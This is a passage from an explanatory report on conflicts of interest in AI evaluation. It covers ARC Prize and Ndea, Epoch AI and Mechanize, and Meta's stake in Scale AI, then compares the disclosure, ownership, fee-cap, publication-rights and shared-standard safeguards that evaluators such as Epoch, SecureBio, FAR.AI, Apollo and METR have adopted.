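Two of the three ARC Prize board members listed on the same page, François Chollet and Mike Knoop, also run Ndea, an AI company pursuing a different approach from the large developers. They could give Ndea an early idea of what the next ARC benchmark will reward. They also have a reason to make the puzzles hard for other companies' models. The foundation tells donors that AI systems "still lack extremely basic capabilities that humans possess", and a start-up with a new method can use the same argument to attract investors. Any bias would therefore make AI progress look slower, the opposite of any bias from Epoch's shares.

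Chollet already held this view when he published the first ARC puzzles in 2019, long before Ndea existed, so the company may have grown out of his convictions more than it shaped them. There is no public evidence that Ndea has benefited from inside knowledge, and ARC Prize has a recusal rule for such conflicts.

Current and former Epoch staff founded the second firm, Mechanize. Tamay Besiroglu announced it with Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett in April 2025, three months after apologising for the secrecy around FrontierMath. The company planned to build simulated workplaces, benchmarks and training data that would enable "the full automation of the economy". It estimated its potential market at about $60 trillion a year, the total earnings of the world's workers. Barnett had already left Epoch, but Besiroglu and Erdil intended to stay for "another month or so", according to *A tech founder is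 getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025).

Many people in the AI safety community were angry. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor. Another critic on X took the announcement as "approximate confirmation" that Epoch's research had contributed directly to work on more capable AI. Others objected that donors who wanted to make AI safer had in effect paid for the early development of a company that would speed up AI progress.

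Dyos reports that Besiroglu's reply addressed automation but not the donors. He argued that wages would rise because people would be more valuable in roles that AI couldn't perform, and that people also have income from sources such as rents, dividends and government welfare. The founders had for some time been open about doubting the usual arguments on AI risk, so a donor who read their work would have had some warning.

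Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, responded in June that Epoch was "not a company incubator". He considered it natural for staff with different beliefs to leave and start their own organisations. According to Epoch AI, it might negotiate a deal "at a fair price" if former employees wanted to make money from work they had done there. Sevilla did not mention any sale to Mechanize.

No evidence supports the strongest version of the donors' complaint, that their grants went to Mechanize. Website Planet names private backers of the company, including Jeff Dean of Google and Nat Friedman, who had also paid for the FrontierMath pilot. Grants did help pay the founders' salaries at Epoch, where they became experts in the subject. Most of their work there was public, so rivals could use it too.

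Epoch's unpublished work included pilots for benchmarks on software engineering and remote work, which are close to what Mechanize set out to build. Selling such work at a fair price would bring in money for Epoch's mission, but Epoch would be negotiating with its own former associate director, and outsiders would have trouble judging the price.

The founders' plans could also have affected what Epoch published before they left. A researcher who hopes to sell tools for automating work has a reason to study automation and to overstate its value. Not long before Mechanize launched, Epoch published an argument by Erdil and Barnett that most of AI's value would come from automating work broadly across the economy. They may simply have believed this and founded the company because of it, and nobody has shown that they altered any figures to benefit the company. Readers in early 2025 would still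 have wanted to know that the two were about to start a business based on the same premise.

### Meta's stake in Scale AI

Scale AI sells training data to AI companies and also tests their models. With the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, it created Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions in more than 100 subjects. The same two organisations produced the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on freelance projects.

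In June 2025, Meta bought 49% of Scale for $14.3 billion, and Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's AI work. Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) noted that rival companies might become wary of sharing data with Scale. Data Phoenix soon relayed reports that OpenAI and Google were dropping Scale's services.

Meta's shares in Scale carry no votes, but Wang was still chairman of Scale's board in July 2026, when Scale AI (2026) announced a new chief executive. Fortune (2026) describes him as Meta's first chief AI officer, so he is in charge of Meta's models and also chairs the board of a company that ranks them.

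Scale and the Center for AI Safety released Humanity's Last Exam in January 2025, before the deal, so Meta's money can't have influenced the original questions. *Nature* published their article about the benchmark, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), seven months after the deal. The authors declared no competing interests, so readers would not learn from the declaration that a developer of AI models owned nearly half of Scale, whose name is at the top of the article. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) came out four months after the deal and lists Wang among its senior authors.

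The most direct risk is that Scale could give Meta questions that other companies don't have. Humanity's Last Exam has a private holdout set, but Scale Labs, which publishes Scale's leaderboards, tests models on the public questions and does not report scores on the private ones. Early access to the private set would therefore do little for Meta's published score. It would matter if someone later used the set to check whether Meta had trained on the public questions. In April 2025, before Meta invested in Scale, people accused it of training on test sets, and an executive then at Meta denied it.

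Meta's results on the exam show no obvious advantage. Meta advertised a score of 58% for its Muse Spark model in "Contemplating mode", in which several agents work on a problem in parallel. Artificial Analysis tested the model in an ordinary reasoning mode, and *Life After Llama* reports the results below. Artificial Analysis (2026) later tested the next version.

| Model | Tester | Score on Humanity's Last Exam |
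|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark, Contemplating mode | Meta | 58% |
| Muse Spark, Thinking mode | Artificial Analysis | 39.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | Artificial Analysis | 41.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Artificial Analysis | 44.7% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | Artificial Analysis | 45% |

The extra agents could explain the 18-point gap between Meta's figure and the outside figure. If Scale had supplied Meta with answers, Muse Spark should have ranked higher than third among these models when Artificial Analysis first tested it.

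Scale's own leaderboards are harder to interpret. Meta's models take the first three places on DistressBench, which measures how well a model supports someone in a crisis, with scores of 88%, 85% and 81%. On a visual reasoning test, Scale Labs puts one Google model and two OpenAI models at the top, so it doesn't favour Meta everywhere. Meta may simply have worked harder on crisis support.

Scale could also favour Meta unintentionally, without leaking a question. When the deal closed, a Meta spokesperson told Axios that the two companies would "deepen the work we do together producing data for AI models". If Scale's staff share one idea of a good answer to a distressed person, that idea may shape both the examples they sell to Meta and the marks they give on DistressBench. An outside group could test this by asking counsellors unconnected to Scale to grade the same answers without knowing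 which model wrote them.

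## The safeguards trackers adopted and what each can prevent

Since the FrontierMath affair, AI trackers and other evaluators have published many rules about whose money they take and what the payer gets in return. The rules are mostly voluntary, and most are enforced only by the organisation that wrote them.

### Disclosure

In its January 2025 clarification, Epoch AI promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to tell the public without being asked. In June, it also promised to name every benchmark's funders when releasing it, keep ownership of its future benchmarks and offer AI companies equitable access to them.

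| Promise | Record to late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Name each benchmark's sponsor | Kept for FrontierMath's Tier 4 and for Open Problems, a newer set |
| Disclose who has the data | Kept for both |
| Tell contributors before they take part | No public record to check |
| Disclose research that AI companies pay for | Kept for evaluations of xAI's and Google's models, but without the fees |
| Own future benchmarks | Kept for Open Problems; OpenAI had already commissioned Tier 4 |
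| Give AI companies equitable access | Offered for Open Problems; only OpenAI had bought it at launch |

FrontierMath Tier 4 was the first test of Epoch AI's disclosure practices. Months before it released the problems, Epoch announced that OpenAI had commissioned them and had exclusive access. When Epoch compared the leading models on them that autumn, its article stated how many of the problems and solutions OpenAI had. Epoch had disclosed none of this in the original FrontierMath announcement.

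The benchmark's front page is vaguer. In May 2026, Epoch AI wrote there only that the project "is supported by OpenAI". A LessWrong reader had found the word "supported" uninformative in 2025. Visitors have to open the detailed results to read the fuller statement.

Epoch has been clearer about paid evaluations. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities* says near the top that xAI commissioned and paid for the work and that Epoch kept full editorial control. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* has a similar note about Google. Epoch still reported weaknesses in both models, writing that Grok 4 leaned on background knowledge and laborious calculation, and that Deep Think showed limited creativity and sometimes struggled with citations. But both notes also invite other developers to buy an evaluation, so Epoch was seeking new customers in the same paragraph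 in which it asserted its independence.

Such notes can't tell readers about the evaluations that nobody ordered. A company that expects a poor result can simply not commission one.

Epoch AI says on its client list that it is committed to disclosing any research sponsorship and data access agreement with industry, but that "for simplicity" it may omit engagements under $30,000. Three $29,000 contracts from one company, worth $87,000 in total, could therefore be left off the list, although Epoch might still mention them in the resulting publications. The list does include OpenAI's two contracts from 2026, each as a single line. If the data audit gave OpenAI's staff any new access to FrontierMath's held-out solutions, Epoch would have to disclose that too under its commitment.

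Even full disclosure may not help readers much. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of the coins in several jars. The estimators saw each jar briefly and from a distance, and got advice from someone who had examined it closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was accurate, and others earned more if it was high. Only some of the estimators advised by the second group knew about that incentive.

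Advisers with a reason to be accurate suggested about $16 on average. Those who gained from high estimates suggested about $20 when the estimator didn't know about the conflict, and about $24 when the estimator did. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but too little to offset the extra exaggeration, so they were less accurate and earned less than those who didn't know. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore proposed that advisers may exaggerate because they expect the listener to discount what they say, and may also feel that a listener who has had fair warning is responsible for the outcome.

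Trackers have more reason to be careful than the advisers did. Epoch publishes under its own name and will want readers to believe its next report, whereas the advisers were strangers in a one-off experiment. Unlike the advisers, a tracker can also avoid the conflict by refusing the contract, and having to name an embarrassing sponsor may persuade it to do so. This is perhaps the most useful effect of a disclosure rule. But readers of a sponsored report have the same difficulty as the estimators. Someone who learns that xAI paid for an evaluation can't tell how many points, if any, to take off Grok 4's score.

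### Ownership and control of the questions

Unlike disclosure, an ownership rule changes what a sponsor can do. Epoch needed its sponsor's permission to share FrontierMath. Under the 2025 pledge, it would no longer need such permission for a new benchmark, and would either publish it or offer every AI company the same access, for a fee if necessary.

Open Problems, which Epoch launched in July 2026, is the main test of that pledge. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes it as a collection of mathematical questions that had resisted serious attempts to solve them, so there was no answer key for a sponsor to see. Each problem comes with a verifier, a program that checks proposed solutions. Checking a solution is often far easier than finding one. For example, it may be practically impossible to factor an enormous number, but anyone can check two proposed factors by multiplying them. Epoch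 alone owns the set, and it sells the verifiers to any buyer to help cover what it pays mathematicians.

OpenAI was the only buyer at the launch, so access was unequal even though the terms were the same for every company. A company with a verifier can check thousands of attempts, while Epoch gives each model four attempts per problem in its own tests. The company could also train a model by rewarding the attempts that pass. A company without a verifier can email a solution to Epoch and wait for the staff to run it.

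This advantage matters less than OpenAI's access to the original FrontierMath answers. A valid solution to an open problem is a discovery however many attempts it took. Epoch also retires each problem once someone solves it and doesn't publish percentage scores. Still, access to a verifier could affect which company solves a problem first, and readers may take that as evidence about which model is better. Epoch asks interested buyers to email and doesn't list a price, so outsiders can't tell whether a university or a small developer could afford a verifier.

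Some evaluators sell nothing of this sort and withhold as much as they can. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do in biology and how well their safeguards work, doesn't give AI companies the solutions to its private tests. It reports only overall statistics, so that developers can't pick out specific tasks to improve on, and it forbids them to train on any of the material. It also adds canary strings, distinctive text that makes a leaked document easier to find, and regularly compares models' results on shared and held-out tasks. When the sets are small, this comparison can reveal only a large advantage on the shared tasks.

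ARC Prize has to send its semi-private puzzles to the companies' servers, so it requires the companies to agree not to retain any data. It can't inspect the servers and acknowledges that some puzzles may leak over time. It therefore replaces the benchmark roughly once a year and watches the gap between models' scores on the public and semi-private puzzles. If the gap narrows, the semi-private puzzles may have leaked.

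That warning sign becomes less useful as models improve, because a model that scores 97% on one set and 95% on the other has little room for a gap. On ARC-AGI-3, the newest version, the public tasks are harder, so models should do better on the semi-private tasks even without a leak. A leak would therefore widen the gap instead of narrowing it.

### Keeping donors away from the tests

The ARC Prize Foundation accepted its first donations from AI companies in November 2025. Five companies became sponsors of ARC-AGI-3, and the foundation said in *Announcing ARC Prize Verified* that the money would pay for more and better games, the software to run them, and outreach to researchers. All five agreed to the foundation's standard testing policy.

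Under the current policy, sponsors may not see private or semi-private tasks, unpublished methods or designs for future benchmarks. They have no say over which models the foundation tests, how it tests them or when it publishes. The foundation also promises to disclose all donors, including those that provide free computing. If it follows these rules, a donor can't pay for the answers or suppress a bad score. But the foundation will still want to keep its donors, and it may well ask the same companies to pay for its next benchmark.

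The most precise rule is ARC Prize's publication deadline. ARC Prize publishes results for an unreleased model no later than 30 days after the model's public release. If the model is already public, the 30 days run from the end of the evaluation. For example, if ARC Prize tests a model on 1 March and the developer releases it on 1 May, the result must appear by 31 May, even if the developer dislikes it.

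Thirty days is still long enough for a bad score to miss the launch, when most people are paying attention. The rule also doesn't require the foundation to publish scores for models that stay private, so a company could have several versions tested and release only the best, much as Meta did on Arena. The foundation guards against this less formally, by telling companies that its tests are not a development tool and that they shouldn't expect repeated rounds of feedback. Outsiders can't fully check whether the foundation has met its deadlines, because they would need to know about every test it ran.

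The foundation also keeps a lot of discretion over which models to test. It generally requires a commercial provider to have revenue of more than $10 million a month, because it reasons that a company with many customers needs a model that is good at more than puzzles. That argument is reasonable, but the requirement favours large companies, which are also the most likely corporate donors. Smaller developers can post their results on a separate community leaderboard, which the foundation doesn't verify by default.

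For ARC-AGI-3, the policy allows two test setups. One is a minimal interface that works the same way for every company. The other includes features that a developer designed to help its model manage long tasks. The foundation labels the two sets of results and reports them separately, but a company remains free to advertise the higher number.

Board members and staff must disclose any shares they hold in a company whose models the foundation tests, and any advisory role or previous or pending job there. They must also stay out of decisions about testing that company's models or publishing the results. This would bar François Chollet and Mike Knoop from decisions about a model from Ndea, their company. Read literally, the rule would not bar them from decisions about OpenAI or Google, which compete with Ndea, or from designing the next benchmark. Extending the rule to competitors would fix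 this, but it would also exclude the benchmark's creator from much of the foundation's work.

An outside panel of academics is supposed to oversee all this. In the original announcement, the foundation named four members, said it expected to add more soon, and asked the panel to audit its testing process. Its current policy lists three: Todd Gureckis of New York University, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute and Vishal Misra of Columbia University. The foundation describes their work as a "high-level review" and says they don't check every result, so the panel can object to an unfair rule but could easily miss an unfair decision about one model. Outsiders can do some of that checking themselves, because the foundation publishes its testing code, along with outputs, costs and scores for individual tasks from its public tests. For ARC-AGI-3, it also publishes replays of the models'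 games.

ARC Prize's appeal to donors is hard to reconcile with its testing policy. The appeal offers supporters possible advisory roles, the chance to "directly influence the direction of frontier AI research" and "first access to new insights". Under the policy, sponsors get no special influence over benchmark development. The appeal dates from early 2025, when the foundation was looking for its first outside donors, so the newer policy probably describes its current practice better. But a company considering a donation would still read the older offer, and the foundation could remove the contradiction by deleting a few lines.

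### Caps, fees and refusals

Other organisations limit how much they take from AI companies. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, sets the clearest limit in *We are committed to transparency*, capping its revenue from for-profit AI developers at 10% of its annual total. The cap includes money from charities acting on a developer's behalf, so developers can't avoid it by paying through a charity. FAR.AI also promises to publish the share of its revenue that comes from work for these developers.

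The rule caps income from AI developers at 10% of total income, which is one-ninth of the income from all other sources. An organisation with $9 million from other sources could accept up to $1 million from AI developers. If it lost half of that $9 million, the limit would fall to $500,000, and it would have to turn away clients when it was already short of money.

The same rule would have tightly limited what Epoch AI could take from AI companies while it developed FrontierMath. If Epoch's only other income in 2024 had been its $4.1 million grant from Coefficient Giving that April, it could have accepted about $459,000 from them. The forum commenter's rough estimate of what FrontierMath cost was $400,000 to $2 million, and only the low end of that range is within the limit. Epoch would probably have had to spread the payments over several years, find more donors or build a smaller benchmark.

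A cap limits how much funding an organisation would lose if AI companies withdrew, but one company can still supply the whole 10%, and one team within the organisation may depend on it entirely. A cap on revenue may also exclude free computing, such as the tokens METR gets from five AI companies, unless the accountants put a value on it.

The evaluator Apollo Research, by contrast, generally asks AI companies to pay. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that AI evaluation should develop like larger, well-established industries, so evaluators should get a fair market price for their work. Apollo leaves open whether something better might replace this arrangement once the field matures.

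Nonprofits have a good practical reason to charge companies for testing their models. If the tests are free, donors in effect subsidise companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars. To avoid this, FAR.AI charges companies market rates where practical, and Epoch tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants do. A fair price also makes it harder for a company to present the fee as a favour.

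Apollo refuses payment that depends on what it finds. It also refuses any grant or investment, outside the evaluation contract, from a company it evaluates or expects to evaluate. These rules remove the direct reward for a favorable report, but as with bond ratings, a client can still reward a helpful evaluator by hiring it again. An evaluator with five equal clients and no other income loses 20% of its revenue if one offended client leaves. FAR.AI, under its cap, would lose no more than 10% if all the AI companies stopped paying.

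In January 2026 Apollo announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. Its ban on investment from the AI companies it evaluates doesn't mention those companies' shareholders, who might also want to invest in Apollo.

### Conflict policies and the right to publish

Apollo's policy also excludes anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it. METR says it reduces conflicts where possible and discloses any that remain in its assessments of companies. This approach is broader because it can cover friendships as well as shares, but it is less definite because METR decides which ties to mention.

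Apollo's and ARC Prize's rules don't fully cover future jobs. ARC Prize's staff must disclose a pending job at a company they test, but someone who writes a lenient report in March and applies to the company in June would have had nothing to disclose when writing it. It would help to require a waiting period before staff can join a company they have evaluated, though this might make it harder for evaluators to recruit.

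A written conflict policy governs only the tracker's own staff. The tracker's contract with an AI company determines what the company may do to a report. METR worked under three quite different arrangements in the first half of 2026.

| METR's publication | The company's power over it |
|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's February risk report | Could redact sensitive information or veto the whole review |
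| Frontier Risk Report | Could withhold its own non-public information or leave silently, but had no right to approve the report |
| Evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | Could block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information |

Anthropic could veto publication of METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), according to an appendix to the review. Anthropic didn't use the veto and made no redactions. The agreement also let METR tell people throughout that it was reviewing the report. This was a valuable protection because, if Anthropic had blocked publication, outsiders would have known that a review existed and could have asked where it was. METR said it wanted future agreements to cover redactions only.

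METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came closer to that aim. METR gave the companies a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, then made only minor edits for accuracy or to add information. But it flagged a company's redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, so readers weren't told that some details supporting the main claims had been removed. METR said that its work depends on good relationships with the companies, and that this affected which redactions it challenged.

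The agreement for GPT-5.6 Sol followed in June and gave OpenAI back some power over METR's conclusions. METR's terms evidently depend on the company, and a better contract with one doesn't bind the next. FAR.AI has at least set a minimum for itself. It will sign confidentiality agreements about unreleased models, but nothing that limits what it can say about public ones. It says it has turned down contracts that restricted its rights, and that it won't withhold a finding merely to protect a company from its competitors.

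### A shared standard

AEF-1 is a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, the group of twelve organisations whose overlapping boards and donors Bak-Coleman criticised. The best argument for it is that if every evaluator insisted on the same terms, AI companies couldn't shop around for a more obliging one. SecureBio, which helped write the standard and has adopted it, groups the requirements under five headings: sufficient access, few conflicts of interest, control over the analysis, transparent methods and protection of sensitive information.

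SecureBio has published how it meets each of them. It asks for a version of the model without safety filters as well as the one the public will get, and reports any lack of access that affected its work. It sometimes asks companies to cover its costs and sometimes takes no money, and it discloses which applies. Companies see the report before publication and may point out confidential business information, but they have no authority to hide a poor result. If SecureBio redacts anything, it tells readers whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions.

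SecureBio goes beyond AEF-1 by publishing its own report or statement alongside the company's account of the same tests, where disclosure is appropriate. Otherwise, a company could quote only the reassuring findings.

METR also contributed to the standard, according to its *Careers* page. But it still had to accept OpenAI's terms for GPT-5.6 Sol, which SecureBio also tested. Helping to write a standard evidently doesn't give an evaluator enough bargaining power to get its terms from every company. AEF-1 would be stronger if the companies signed it too, or if an outsider checked each evaluation against it. SecureBio is describing its own conduct, and readers can't check most of its account.

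Nor would a common standard stop evaluators with the same donors from all choosing to study the same risks.

### Who chooses and pays the measurer

All these safeguards still let an AI company decide who tests its unreleased models, and often who gets paid for it. Other industries have tried removing that choice. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the legal limit, and the factories went on to pollute less. The experiment changed several things at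 once, so it doesn't show how much a central pool would achieve without the repeat measurements.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a similar pool for AI. Each leading company would contribute about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million for a company that spends $19 billion a year and $50 million for one that spends $100 billion. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, set the qualifications for assessors, and choose and pay them. It would also rotate them so that none worked with one company for too long.

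At those rates, five companies would together pay between $50 million and $250 million a year. METR recently raised $71 million in commitments, so even the lower figure would change the field. A company that disliked a report could no longer punish the assessor by taking its business elsewhere.

But if the fund were voluntary, the companies could stop contributing, and they would share an interest in undemanding assessors. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, could provide the first money and bring the founding members together. That would help the fund start quickly, but it would also let the companies shape it from the beginning. Rotating assessors would also be difficult while so few organisations can do this work. Nor could the fund make a company hand over an unreleased model.

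Governments could do the measuring themselves. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of public AI institutes that published guidance for outside evaluators in July 2026. Tax funding would free an institute from AI companies and private donors, but not from politics. The network's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) says that it used to be the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, that it has refocused on the science of evaluation, and that its members want to build trust in AI and support its adoption. A government that hopes its citizens and businesses will use more AI has an interest in reassuring results, and the next government may have different priorities. An institute without the legal power to demand access to a model would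 also need the developer's goodwill, as METR does.

Only a law can deal with a company that refuses to be audited. Koivula and Tlaie note that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already sets out circumstances that call for independent assessment. But a legal duty to have an audit doesn't guarantee an independent auditor. As a cautionary example, they cite Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron and overlooked signs of fraud before the company collapsed. Enron was required to have an auditor, but it was also paying Arthur Andersen millions in consulting fees. A law requiring AI audits would also need to settle who chooses the auditor and who pays.

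Pools, institutes and audits would mostly help with judgements about safety, and much less with ordinary measures of progress. A safety audit of OpenAI wouldn't show whether Arena's rules favoured OpenAI's models, and a public institute is unlikely to run a leaderboard that ranks chatbots by popular vote. Those rankings will probably continue to rely on subscribers, customers and donors for funding.

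The AI companies accept outside assessment in principle. OpenAI says that independent evaluations play a "critical role" in safety. In a 2025 report on its members' practices, the Frontier Model Forum says outside assessors can confirm a company's results, test its claims by different methods and supply missing expertise. But it insists that they complement internal work rather than replace it. It also says that developers decide when and how deeply to involve assessors, and should give them only the minimum information necessary.

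The forum is right to worry about security, because an assessor with poor protections could leak a dangerous model. But a company that decides what access is necessary can withhold the evidence an assessor most needs. METR, for example, changed its mind about the pace of Anthropic's research only after seeing the company's internal data. The forum also lets a company's own staff do assessments if they are sufficiently independent of the teams that built and tested the safeguards. These staff may be excellent critics, but they still work for the company they are assessing.

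The forum agrees with the trackers that the present funding arrangements won't last. It says outside assessment can't reach the necessary depth and scale without a clear economic model, and it lists sustainable funding among the remaining tasks. It doesn't propose a funding pool or any other way to pay for the work.
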